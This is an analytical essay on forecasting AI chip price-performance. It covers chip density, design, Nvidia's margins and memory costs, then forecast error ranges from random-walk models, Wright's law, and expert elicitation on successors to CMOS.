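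A user called romeo estimated the sources of the 40%. With the number format held constant, FLOP/s per square millimetre had been growing about 35% a year. Density contributed about 25% a year and chip design only about 10% (1.25 × 1.1 ≈ 1.38).

romeo also forecast price-performance up to 2045, on the condition that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do) before then. Density growth would slow to between 10% and 20% a year, and FLOP/s per square millimetre would grow about 25% a year on average. Chip area would also become cheaper. Nvidia's shrinking profit margin would give a one-off fourfold gain, which is 7% a year over 20 years, and better manufacturing would add 5% a year. Together these give about 12.5% a year, and 1.25 × 1.125 ≈ 1.4.

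So romeo expects price-performance to keep growing at its past rate, but only because cheaper silicon makes up for slower growth in density. The table shows how much a ten-year result depends on each factor. The first row uses 15% for density growth, the middle of romeo's range, and each later row changes one factor.

| Assumption | Growth per year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Density 15%, design 10%, area per dollar 12.5% | 42% | 34× |
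| Density grows 25% a year, as before | 55% | 79× |
| Density grows 10% a year | 36% | 22× |
| Design stops improving | 29% | 13× |
| Nvidia's margin doesn't shrink | 33% | 17× |
| Nvidia's margin shrinks fully within ten years | 53% | 68× |
| Area per dollar doesn't grow at all | 26.5% | 10× |

Over ten years, what happens to Nvidia's margin changes the result by a factor of four, slightly more than whether density grows 10% or 25% a year. Nesov doubted that manufacturing would make silicon cheaper, because wafers are becoming more complicated to produce.

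In the same exchange, romeo and Nesov expected about the same amount of computation by 2045, and their disagreement about hardware improvement was mostly a difference in what they measured. romeo had forecast computing power from the supply side, with chip production growing 30% a year and chips improving 20% a year, for a total of 56%. Nesov's approach, once he allowed for slowly rising investment, corresponded to 10% more spending and 40% better price-performance each year, for a total of 54%. Nesov's 40% is twice romeo's 20% because price-performance includes changes in the price of silicon and romeo's figure doesn't.

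### Can designers keep finding improvements?

Pessimists think the known sources of past gains are nearly used up, while optimists expect engineers to invent new ones. Nesov is wary of discounting any gain as a one-off, because the long trend probably always consisted of one-off gains, and different people noticed different ones at different times.

Transistor counts allow a check on how much design has contributed recently. The H100 has 80 billion transistors. Blackwell has 208 billion and Rubin has 336 billion, according to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026). Dividing each chip's peak speed by its transistor count gives:

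| Peak FLOP/s per transistor | H100 (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 12,400 | 10,800 | 11,900 |
| 8-bit | 25,000 | 21,600 | 52,100 |

Rubin does slightly less 16-bit arithmetic per transistor than the H100 did, but about twice as much 8-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit gain works out to 20% a year, though all of it came in the latest generation. Optimists and pessimists can therefore cite the same chips as evidence. Business Chief's *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight* reports that when Huang presented Rubin, he credited its large gain partly to a proprietary number format. The table suggests that Nvidia devoted more of the chip to short formats, which it can't keep doing forever.

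AI may help designers find the next improvement. Dally said in 2026 that an AI tool could adapt Nvidia's library of standard cells to a new manufacturing process overnight, a job that used to take eight people about ten months. This saves time, but it doesn't yet show that AI makes each transistor do more.

Nvidia's next architecture after Rubin, called Feynman, should arrive around 2028 if Nvidia keeps to its two-year schedule. If Feynman does at least 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations per transistor as Rubin, chip design will still be improving by more than 20% a year, and pessimists should become less confident. A ratio below 1.1 would support their view. But a single generation can be misleading, since Blackwell alone would have suggested that design had stopped improving.

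### Who pays for research if AI spending levels off?

Another participant in the LessWrong exchange thought even 40% a year was too optimistic after a plateau, because research budgets would stop growing when chip sales did, and improvement could fall to almost nothing.

If density and design improved at romeo's rates for five years and then stopped, the 34-fold gain in the table would shrink to about 11-fold. But a slump would probably also reduce Nvidia's margin, and would do so before the loss of research affected products. Buyers might therefore see unusually fast gains in price-performance just after a crash and unusually slow ones several years later.

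There are two main replies. New manufacturing technology takes many years to develop, so much of what companies learn from the present boom will reach products only in the 2030s. Phones and other devices also need better transistors, and their makers could keep paying for them.

The argument about phones has weakened. In 2025 romeo put AI's share of TSMC's leading processes at 5% to 10%. In *Jensen Huang*, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel cites SemiAnalysis estimates that AI would take 60% of one such process, N3, in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The figures cover different sets of processes, but phone makers clearly pay for a much smaller part of the newest capacity than they used to.

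Nobody has been able to test the argument, because spending keeps rising. Nvidia's annual revenue grew from $27 billion in 2022 to $216 billion in 2025, according to WTOP News' *Nvidia CEO heralds ‘inference inflection’ as next phase of AI boom* (2026). Growth may also slow without a slump. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that very large data centres take years to build. Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Chipmakers' income would still rise if growth slowed in this way.

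If AI chip spending levels off by 2030, as Nesov's calculation suggests it might, the annual reports that Nvidia, TSMC and ASML publish in early 2032 will show whether their research budgets kept growing. In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, research spending has to rise about 14% a year to keep price-performance growing at 27.5%. Budget growth at that rate despite flat sales would rebut the pessimists' argument, while flat or falling budgets would support it.

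### Will something replace CMOS in time?

This dispute matters much more for 2045 or 2050 than for the next ten years. Even stacked transistors, which are still CMOS, may not be commercial until 2036, so a more radical replacement is unlikely to affect forecasts for the next decade. Over a 20-year period, a single tenfold gain at any time adds about 12% a year to the average growth rate, more than romeo expects from chip design.

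Cotra expected a replacement for silicon eventually, but many pessimists doubt that a new technology can catch up with one so mature. romeo's forecast is in between, with occasional jumps from new kinds of computing.

News of "new kinds of AI chip" can be misleading because the chips may still use ordinary CMOS transistors. The start-ups Groq and Cerebras, for example, arrange memory and arithmetic very differently from Nvidia but still build their chips from these transistors. Such chips provide evidence about how much design can improve, but little about a replacement for CMOS.

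Nvidia says it is mass-producing a network switch that turns electrical signals into light right beside the chip, using a process it developed with TSMC. The switch only uses light to carry data, rather than computing with it, but the ability to combine optical parts with silicon in large numbers would solve one of the problems in building an optical computer.

The earliest useful sign would be an independent test, by the end of 2030, in which an optical or analogue computer runs a current large AI model more cheaply and with less energy than the best GPU. The lack of such a result by then would mean little for 2050. TSMC's plans offer a later check. In 2026 they extended three years ahead, to 2029, so if its 2033 plans still include no alternative to CMOS for logic, mass production of one before 2036 will be very unlikely.

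### Will buyers benefit when costs fall?

A chip's price can change a lot while the chip stays the same. Suppose a chip costs $8,000 to make, including $4,000 for memory, and sells for $32,000. Its maker's gross margin is then 75% of the price. The table shows what happens if the price of memory or the margin changes.

| Change | Price of the chip | FLOP/s per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32,000 | 1.0 |
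| Memory doubles in price; the maker adds only the extra cost | $36,000 | 0.89 |
| Memory doubles in price; the maker keeps a 75% margin | $48,000 | 0.67 |
| The margin falls to 50% | $16,000 | 2.0 |
| Memory doubles in price and the margin falls to 50% | $24,000 | 1.33 |

The best and worst rows differ by a factor of three, equal to more than three years of progress at 40% a year.

romeo's fourfold gain is at the generous end. A company with a 75% margin could cut its price to a quarter only by giving up its whole margin, including the money that pays for its research. The gain is also smaller for anyone who buys a complete data centre. One participant in the exchange put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a data centre's total cost, so removing it would provide only a third more computation per dollar. Nesov estimated that avoidable chip margins were at most about 60% of the cost of a training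 system. Removing that much would provide 2.5 times as much computation, but he noted that it would save less than three years of progress and could happen only once.

Optimists expect competition to bring margins down. WTOP News reports that Google and Meta, which are developing their own processors, are giving Nvidia its first serious challenge in AI chips. But competitors need factory capacity and memory. Dwarkesh Patel notes that Nvidia has committed nearly $100 billion to buying chip production, memory and packaging, and that SemiAnalysis expects the total to reach $250 billion. Huang agreed that few others could make such commitments.

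Memory is already scarce. The chief executive of SK Hynix, one of three companies that make the stacked memory for AI chips, expects the shortage to last through 2030. He benefits from high prices, but he also knows how much capacity his company is building. Until the shortage ends, memory could get more expensive while arithmetic gets cheaper, and a buyer might see little improvement overall.

Rental prices suggest that in early 2026 a dollar bought less computation on the same chip than before. Huang said in March that cloud companies were charging more for Nvidia's six-year-old Ampere chips, the generation that includes the A100, and that prices for short-notice rental were "skyrocketing". He took the rise as proof that his chips stay useful for a long time, a claim that helps Nvidia sell them. Scarcity is at least as good an explanation, since he also said that customers couldn't find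 a GPU if they tried.

Nvidia's annual report in early 2030 will show whether its gross margin has shrunk. A fall from 75% to 60% would cut prices by 37.5% if manufacturing costs stayed the same. SK Hynix's chief executive predicts a memory shortage through 2030, so 2031 is the year to check whether supply has caught up. If memory is still scarce in 2031, or Nvidia's margin is still near 75% in the 2030 report, forecasters should stop assuming that lower costs soon lead to lower prices.

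### Will FLOP/s still measure progress?

Two hardware researchers argued in 2026 that trends in FLOP/s and memory bandwidth will describe AI computing less and less well. One reason is that the share of peak speed that programs reach can change without new hardware. Chips are also becoming less alike, so the same figure can mean different things on different designs.

No single number can rank Groq's chips against Rubin. Groq's chips keep data in fast memory on the chip itself and have no separate stacked memory, so they score zero on a count of stacked-memory bandwidth, even though each moves about 150 trillion bytes a second, nearly seven times as many as Rubin. But each Groq chip holds only 500 million bytes, while Rubin holds 288 billion, so it would take 576 Groq chips to store as much as one Rubin.

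Nvidia has licensed Groq's technology and now combines Groq chips with its own Rubin GPUs. The Rubin GPUs process the user's text and do the calculations that need a large memory, while the Groq chips help generate each token. Huang suggested that customers who need very fast answers devote about a quarter of a data centre to Groq chips. Adding up the chips' peak FLOP/s would miss most of the benefit of combining them.

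The proposed remedy is to forecast each type of chip separately, based on whatever limits that type. For wafer-sized chips, for example, the limit might be TSMC's capacity to make the connections. The criticism matters for American export rules, which rely partly on peak operations per second and the bandwidth of separate memory chips. A powerful chip of an unusual design could fall below the rules' thresholds.

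According to 鉅亨網's *黃仁勳揭AI新時代藍圖*, Huang told Stanford students in 2026 to judge AI systems by the valuable output they produce per unit of energy. This measure would capture the differences between designs, but there is no agreed way to value the output, and it mixes hardware gains with software gains. It also favours companies that sell complete systems, such as Nvidia.

For now, the criticism affects long-range forecasts more than short-range ones, because even the researchers who made it expect GPUs to remain dominant until 2028. Separate forecasts for new designs might not be more accurate, since they would rely on very little historical data. If chips other than GPUs and similar designs like Google's TPUs take more than a fifth of AI chip spending by the end of 2029, a single FLOP/s trend will no longer be good enough.

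### What would settle each dispute

| Dispute | When to look | What to look for | How to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can designers keep finding improvements? | Around the end of 2028 | 8-bit FLOP/s per transistor of Nvidia's Feynman, compared with Rubin | At least 1.5 times favours the optimists; less than 1.1 times favours the pessimists |
| Who pays for research after a plateau? | Early 2032, if AI chip spending levels off by 2030 | Research budgets of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Growth near 14% a year favours the optimists; flat or falling budgets favour the pessimists |
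| Will something replace CMOS in time? | End of 2030 | Independent tests of optical or analogue computers on a current large model | A win over the best GPU on both cost and energy favours the optimists |
| Will something replace CMOS in time? | 2033 | TSMC's published manufacturing plans | No alternative for logic makes mass production before 2036 very unlikely |
| Will buyers benefit when costs fall? | Early 2030 | Nvidia's gross margin | Below 60% favours the optimists; near 75% favours the pessimists |
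| Will buyers benefit when costs fall? | 2031 | Supply and price of stacked memory | A continuing shortage favours the pessimists |
| Will FLOP/s still measure progress? | End of 2029 | Share of AI chip spending on designs unlike GPUs and TPUs | More than a fifth means that forecasters need separate trends |

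## How large an error do past trends tell us to expect?

Several of these disputes will stay open until the 2030s, so anyone who has to plan before then needs a range, and past forecasting errors are one way to set it. If AI chips follow their recent trend about as closely as other technologies have followed theirs, there is a 90% chance that a dollar will buy between 2 and 30 times as much performance in five years as it does now. This range is much wider than the one implied by the published interval on the growth rate.

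### Why an interval on a growth rate is too narrow

Epoch AI's estimate of 49% annual growth in price-performance has a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Compounding its ends over five years gives 4.7 and 12.6 times today's performance per dollar. But this interval, like most published ranges, covers only uncertainty about the past average growth rate.

A prediction interval also has to allow for future shocks, such as a memory shortage, a delayed factory or a better number format. More data would narrow the interval on the past average but couldn't remove the uncertainty from these shocks. Even if the average growth rate were exactly 49% a year, ordinary year-to-year variation could easily put the level after five years anywhere from 2.9 to 18 times today's.

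The published interval may be too narrow even for the average. Epoch AI calculated it by refitting the trend to random samples of the data. If this method counts the twelve quarters as independent, it overstates the amount of evidence, because neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips at the same prices.

### Measuring the errors of past forecasts

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates how wide a prediction interval should be by making thousands of forecasts of past costs. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, beer and PVC.

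Their model is a random walk with drift:

log(cost this year) = log(cost last year) + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. For performance per dollar, the same equation applies with the signs reversed.

In the random walk model, shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes a chip 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%. The more common method fits a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and assumes that costs will return to that line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the next few years.

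They tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available by then. For each technology and starting year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead. Comparing these forecasts with what happened gave 6,391 errors. They then divided each error by the technology's volatility so that they could pool the errors for steady products such as milk with those for erratic ones such as computer memory.

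### The error formula

If the shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the error in the logarithm is:

variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the yearly volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With average growth of 49% and a *K* of 0.25, growth falls between 16% and 91% in about two-thirds of years. *τ* is the number of years ahead, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

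The first term, *K*²*τ*, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new one, and the variances of independent shocks add up. The typical error from these shocks therefore grows with the square root of time and is twice as large four years ahead as one year ahead.

The second term, *K*²*τ*²/*m*, comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging *m* noisy changes, so the estimate has a variance of *K*²/*m*. The same error recurs in each of the *τ* years, which multiplies the error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². The two terms are equal when *τ* = *m*, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, misjudging the drift adds more variance than new shocks do.

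The 90% range runs from the median forecast divided by e^(1.645σ) to the median multiplied by e^(1.645σ), where σ is the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). This assumes that *K* is known. If the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same few changes, 1.645 becomes 1.76 for fifteen changes and 2.92 for three.

### What the hindcasts showed

Errors grew with time about as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted. The likely reason is that shocks last longer than a year, so a good year tends to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next year. With *θ* = 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual ones at nearly every forecast length from 1 to 20 years.

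*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives an approximation of the correction for long forecasts from long records. It multiplies the variance by about (1 + *θ*)² ÷ (1 + *θ*²), which is 1.9 when *θ* = 0.63. With the same *θ*, the full formula gives 1.7 for a five-year forecast from fifteen yearly changes.

Farmer and Lafond chose the value 0.63 to fit the actual forecast errors. When they estimated *θ* separately for each technology, the average was only 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. The higher value may compensate for other faults in the model, such as drifts that change over time. It is still the safer choice for a range meant to contain the truth as often as it should, because it fits the actual errors.

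The hindcasts are also evidence against discarding old data. Forecasts based on longer records had smaller errors, up to at least 16 yearly changes, and the errors shrank by about as much as the formula predicts. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about a decade, though few of the technologies had records long enough to test this.

One of their forecasts of the real future is now old enough to check. In 2013 a solar module cost 82 cents per watt, and their model implies a median of about 30 cents for 2023. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives a typical cost of 26 cents for that year, in 2020 dollars. The median was close, but the model's 95% range ran from 7 cents to $1.26, which was wide enough to include most plausible costs.

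### Faster technologies are less predictable

The technologies that improved fastest also had the most volatile costs. The table converts Farmer and Lafond's estimates into growth in what a dollar buys. Multiplying and dividing a five-year forecast by the factor in the last column gives a 90% range, based on fifteen past changes and assuming independent shocks.

| Technology | Years of data | Growth per year | *K* | Five-year factor |
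|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 20 | 79% | 0.32 | 3.9 |
| Transistors | 38 | 65% | 0.24 | 2.8 |
| DRAM | 37 | 57% | 0.38 | 5.0 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 43% | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 11% | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Milk | 79 | 2% | 0.02 | 1.1 |

This relationship gives a rough estimate of *K* for AI chips. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to it, which give *K* values of 0.26 and 0.32 for a technology growing 49% a year. The record for AI chips themselves is very short, but it is consistent with these values. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar was 23% higher for chips bought in 2024 than for those bought in 2023, and 91% higher again for chips bought in 2025. The standard deviation of those two changes, in logarithms, is 0.31.

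### A worked example for AI chips

The following illustrative calculation assumes growth of 49% a year, a *K* of 0.25 (about the same as for transistors) and fifteen past yearly changes.

1. After five years, the median is 1.49⁵, or about 7.3 times today's performance per dollar.
2. The variance is 0.25² × (5 + 25/15) = 0.417, so the standard deviation is 0.645.
3. The factor for a 90% range is e^(1.645 × 0.645), or about 2.9.
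4. Dividing and multiplying 7.3 by 2.9 gives a range of about 2.5 to 21.

After ten years the median is 54. The table shows how the ranges change under other assumptions.

| Method | 90% range after 5 years | 90% range after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding the interval of 36% to 66% | 4.7–13 | 22–159 |
| Future shocks only, with the rate known exactly | 2.9–18 | 15–200 |
| Fifteen past changes | 2.5–21 | 10–290 |
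| Fifteen past changes, correlated shocks | 1.8–29 | 5.7–510 |
| Three past changes | 1.6–33 | 3.6–810 |

At ten years, the upper end of the compounded interval is about seven times the lower end. That ratio rises to 29 with fifteen past changes, and to about 90 with correlated shocks.

Fifteen changes is a generous assumption, because the 49% comes from only three years of data. With three changes, most of the five-year variance comes from not knowing the true trend. If *K* also had to be estimated from those three changes, the five-year range would run from 0.5 to more than 100. A forecaster with only three years of prices therefore can't rule out that a dollar will buy less computation in 2031 than it does now. Ruling that out requires information from other technologies or older chips.

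The longer record of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs provides about 18 yearly changes, but a forecaster who uses it should also use its lower growth rate, 41% a year in 16-bit arithmetic. With the same *K* and independent shocks, the median growth factor after five years is 5.6, with a range of 2.0 to 16.

None of these ranges allows for a wrong starting price. Cotra's correction in 2022 raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy by a factor of about nine, which is larger than any ordinary five-year shock in the table. Climate economists have made a similar mistake. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their solar forecasts with scenarios from 13 climate-economy models and found that 85% of the scenarios put costs in 2040 above their median forecast. Most of the gap disappeared once they corrected the models' outdated starting costs.

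### Does cost fall with time or with production?

The method so far treats progress as something that happens with the passing of time, as in Moore's law. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aircraft, proposed a different rule in 1936. Wright's law relates the cost of a unit to *Q*, the total number of units ever produced:

cost = constant × *Q*^(−*w*)

Each doubling of *Q* then lowers the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines as 1 − 2^(−*w*). In the data of Lafond and colleagues, *w* is 0.85 for transistors and 0.68 for DRAM, so each doubling cut the cost of transistors by about 44% and the cost of DRAM by about 38%. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

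*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested the two laws and four alternatives by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between the laws were about a tenth as large as those between technologies, so knowing which technology one is forecasting matters much more than choosing the right law. An alternative that combined time and production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

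Lafond and colleagues later found a slight advantage for Wright's law on 51 technologies, mainly in the longest-range forecasts. But their Wright's law forecasts used actual later production figures, which nobody would have known at the time. The two tests also share most of their data and one researcher, Farmer, so they aren't independent evidence.

The laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If the logarithm of total production rises by *r* each year, Wright's law implies that the logarithm of cost falls by *w* × *r* each year, which is a steady trend over time. For transistors, *r* was 0.582 and *w* was 0.849, which implies a yearly fall of 0.494, close to the measured 0.498. Booms and slumps in yearly production make little difference, because a running total smooths them out. Nagy and colleagues had too few technologies with irregular production growth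 to tell the laws apart.

### If AI chip production surges or stalls

The choice between the laws matters once production departs from its trend. Li estimated that the 8-bit computing capacity of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If price-performance normally grows 49% when total capacity grows 2.6-fold, *w* is about 0.42 (ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.6) and the learning rate is 25%. This estimate is crude because the two growth figures come from different periods.

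| Growth in total capacity sold | Growth in price-performance under Wright's law | After 5 years, Wright | After 5 years, Moore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 78% | 18× | 7.3× |
| 2.6-fold a year | 49% | 7.3× | 7.3× |
| 1.5-fold a year | 18% | 2.3× | 7.3× |

Growth in total capacity could stall even if sales didn't fall. If yearly sales of capacity stopped growing, the total would grow 1.6-fold in the first year but only 1.2-fold in the fifth.

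A forecast based on Wright's law is also less certain when production speeds up, because the forecaster's error in estimating *w* then applies to more doublings each year. In the four-fold case, this roughly doubles the second term of the error formula.

These results assume that production causes the fall in cost. The opposite is also plausible, since AI developers buy more computing capacity when it gets cheaper. If that explained the whole correlation, a surge in orders would not lower future prices, and it could raise them for a while if memory or factory capacity ran short. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of production during the Second World War, when governments ordered equipment for reasons that had little to do with its price. It found that higher demand did lower costs, but also that a plain time trend predicted costs about as well as production did. The answer for chips is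 probably between the last two columns of the table.

A forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to decide what counts as production. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, says uncertainty comes partly from whether experience with one version of a technology improves other versions. Similarly, TSMC's experience with phone processors may help it make AI chips. If it does, cumulative production should include those processors. That total is much larger than the total for AI chips alone and has grown more slowly, so an AI boom or slump would change it by a smaller percentage.

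The two laws now give different forecasts for solar power. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept growing at their present rates, they would supply all useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Extrapolating a steady time trend gives a median cost for solar electricity of $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law, with slower growth in production, gives $12 to $15. The forecasts may diverge sooner for AI chips, because chip sales are growing much faster and depend on budgets that can't keep rising at this rate.

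### Are AI chips like the other technologies?

The ranges for AI chips rely on errors that forecasters would have made about other products, most of which are very different from chips. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals and only four are computer or electronic hardware. When Farmer and Lafond checked their results by removing half the technologies at random, the pattern of errors hardly changed. But a random half still consists mostly of chemicals, so this check doesn't show that the formula works for chips.

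The choice of technologies probably also makes the errors look too small. Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had clearly improved over the whole record and dropped 13 others, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving. Researchers also tend to publish cost histories for successful products.

On the other hand, poor data may have made some errors too large. Televisions improved greatly over the period covered, but the data include only their prices. For chips, measuring performance per dollar avoids only part of this problem, because a 4-bit operation is less useful than a 16-bit one.

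The AI chip data also have a weakness that affects *K*. Epoch AI's series grows in bursts, mainly when buyers switch to a new generation of chips. A forecaster who extended the 6% growth rate of mid-2024 would have expected a gain of about 9% by the end of 2025, but performance per dollar rose about 2.4-fold. Yearly figures smooth out some of these jumps, but chip generations last about two years, so a sample of only a few yearly changes may still include too many or too few jumps.

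### When the trend breaks

The formula assumes that the drift stays the same. Farmer and Lafond didn't model breaks in the trend, but several of their technologies had them, so the pooled errors include the effects of those breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. This is reassuring for an average technology, but it doesn't help much when there are specific reasons to expect a break, such as a nearby physical limit.

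The end of Dennard scaling shows how badly the method can fail. Suppose a forecaster in November 2004 had used it with a *K* of 0.25, fifteen past changes and correlated shocks, and had assumed that clock speeds would keep doubling every 18 months. The median forecast for 2014 would have been about 100 times the starting speed, with a 90% range of 11 to 960 times. The actual gain was less than twofold, which had a probability of about 1 in 500 under the model.

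A forecast of total performance would have been more accurate, because designers switched to multiple cores. Price-performance is also less likely to break from its trend in this way than clock speed or transistor density, though designers may eventually run out of ways to replace a lost source of improvement.

A forecaster can allow for a slowdown by splitting the cost into components and forecasting each one. Baumgärtner and Farmer did this for electricity. The cost of solar modules has fallen 12% a year since 1990, and so have the other costs of building a solar farm. For wind power, turbines became 4% cheaper each year, but the other building costs didn't fall. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a single trend fitted to the total would not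 predict.

The same could happen to AI chips. Suppose that arithmetic circuits and memory each initially account for half of a system's cost. The arithmetic a dollar buys grows 49% a year, while the memory bandwidth a dollar buys grows 7.8% a year, its long-run rate for Nvidia's GPUs. If customers need a fixed amount of bandwidth for each operation, the price-performance of the whole system grows 25% in the first year but only 9% in the tenth. After ten years it has improved about fourfold, compared with 54-fold for arithmetic alone, although neither component's trend has changed. Price-performance would improve more for customers who can increase the number of operations they do with each number fetched from memory.

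A forecaster can account for a physical limit by adding a ceiling that slows growth gradually, as *GATE* does. The simplest way to account for a sudden break is to mix two forecasts. Suppose there is a 75% chance that growth stays at 49% a year and a 25% chance that it drops to 15% after five years. If both forecasts use fifteen past changes and assume independent shocks, the median forecast for growth over ten years falls from 54-fold to 40-fold, and the 90% range changes from 10–290-fold to about 5.4–250-fold. The possible break lowers the bottom of the range by almost half but the top by only about an eighth.

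The 25% in this example is an assumption. The price record can't provide a better number because a trend that has not yet broken contains little information about when it will. That probability has to come from people who know the technology and its limits.

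## How should experts' estimates be collected, combined and corrected?

Researchers learn most from experts by interviewing them separately, asking for ranges rather than single numbers, and testing those ranges on questions with known answers. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so forecasters should widen them. Combining the ranges takes more care, because averaging the estimates of two experts who expect different futures may produce a forecast that neither expects.

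### An elicitation on successors to CMOS

Morgan (2023), in *Demonstration of Expert Elicitation as a Tool in Critical Technology Assessment*, describes a small elicitation on technologies that might one day replace CMOS. Granger Morgan led it for the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment (NNCTA), a one-year pilot project with funding from the US National Science Foundation. His team worked in five steps:

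1. They wrote the questions and revised them several times with experts in the field. Newkirk did something similar for another elicitation of semiconductor experts, trying out the categories of chips on two people first.
2. They interviewed each expert alone over Zoom and recorded the conversation.
3. They asked whether the expert agreed with published reviews that no completely new technology was likely to replace CMOS within ten years.
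4. They showed the expert a diagram of the stages a new chip technology passes through on its way to market. Many experts found it too simple and described technologies that had taken other routes.
5. From a list of a dozen technologies, the expert chose the two or three they knew best, placed each in one of the stages, and answered detailed questions about its development, performance, cost and uses.

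The team had done seven interviews by June 2023 and hoped to do up to ten. The experts broadly agreed that no drop-in replacement for CMOS was likely within ten years, though some thought one was plausible later.

Several experts discussed the same three candidates: carbon nanotube transistors, 2D transistors (made from sheets of material a few atoms thick), and negative-capacitance transistors, which are meant to switch at a lower voltage. They thought it would cost about $100 million to demonstrate any one of these working with an older CMOS process, and about $1 billion to prove it commercially viable. All three use new materials, and researchers would need production equipment for full-size 300 mm wafers to find out how much the transistors vary and how many work.

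The experts also explained why tunnel transistors, once a leading candidate, had stalled. In simulations, these transistors switched faster and used less energy, but real devices improved only slightly because engineers couldn't make the material uniform enough. Someone who had read only the simulations would have been too optimistic.

NNCTA's final report, in October 2023, still called the $100 million figure an early result, and the team doesn't appear to have published results from a larger set of interviews. The report recommended a broader survey of experts. It noted that the industry's IRDS roadmap covers 14 categories of possible successors to CMOS but gives numerical estimates of technical potential for only eight.

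Seven interviews are too few to show what the whole field believes. Even if 35% of all experts disagreed with the ten-year judgement, seven experts chosen at random would all agree with it about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The cost estimates rest on even fewer opinions, because seven experts who each choose two or three of the twelve technologies give 14 to 21 answers, or fewer than two per technology on average. "About $100 million" was an order-of-magnitude estimate, so it could mean anything from $30 million to $300 million. The estimates also don't cover when anyone will spend the money or how likely success would be.

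A few good interviews can identify obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *Imec, ASML and TSMC build complementary 2D material transistors* reports that the three companies have since made both n-type and p-type 2D transistors on a 300 mm wafer, the kind of test the experts had said was necessary. The main obstacle has been electrical resistance where the metal contacts meet the 2D material.

Experts' estimates also depend on how researchers ask for them. *The impact of expert selection, elicitation design and R&D assumptions* (Anadon, Liu and colleagues) combined five studies with 66 solar-power experts and found that in-person interviews were associated with more optimistic cost estimates for 2030.

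### Experts against simple models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked whether experts predict costs better than simple models do by comparing both kinds of forecast for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The expert forecasts came from past elicitations. The four modelling methods extrapolated past costs, either with time, as in Moore's law, or with the amount installed, as in Wright's law, using only data from before each forecast's starting year.

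CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* found that the models did better than the experts. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Experts and models both tended to underestimate progress, with medians above the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

The result about ranges mostly shows that experts are overconfident, since a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome. The medians are better evidence of knowledge, but there are only six of them. If experts and models were equally good, the models would do better in at least five of six comparisons 11% of the time. The technologies also influence each other, and no forecast reached more than ten years ahead. Meng and her co-authors caution against concluding that models are better in most cases.

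For AI chips, the study supports starting from the past trend wherever there is a long price record. It doesn't show how to forecast carbon-nanotube processors, which have no price record. Chip designers also know about products that will go on sale in two years, information that a model fitted to past prices leaves out. The pessimism found in the study probably doesn't apply to chip forecasts. Meng and colleagues attribute it mostly to policies and market changes that sped up the shift to clean energy, and chip forecasters have made large errors in both directions.

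Forecasters can ask experts about a technology's features instead of its future cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex each component's design was and how much it had to be customised, then looked up how fast costs had fallen for technologies with similar features. When they tested this method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs. For chips, forecasters could ask experts whether a new transistor needs new materials or new factory equipment, then check how long earlier changes of that kind took.

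### Widening ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence is common in many fields. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report that actual values fall outside experts' ranges too often. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023), which analyses 6,761 expert forecasts with known outcomes, notes that underconfidence is rare.

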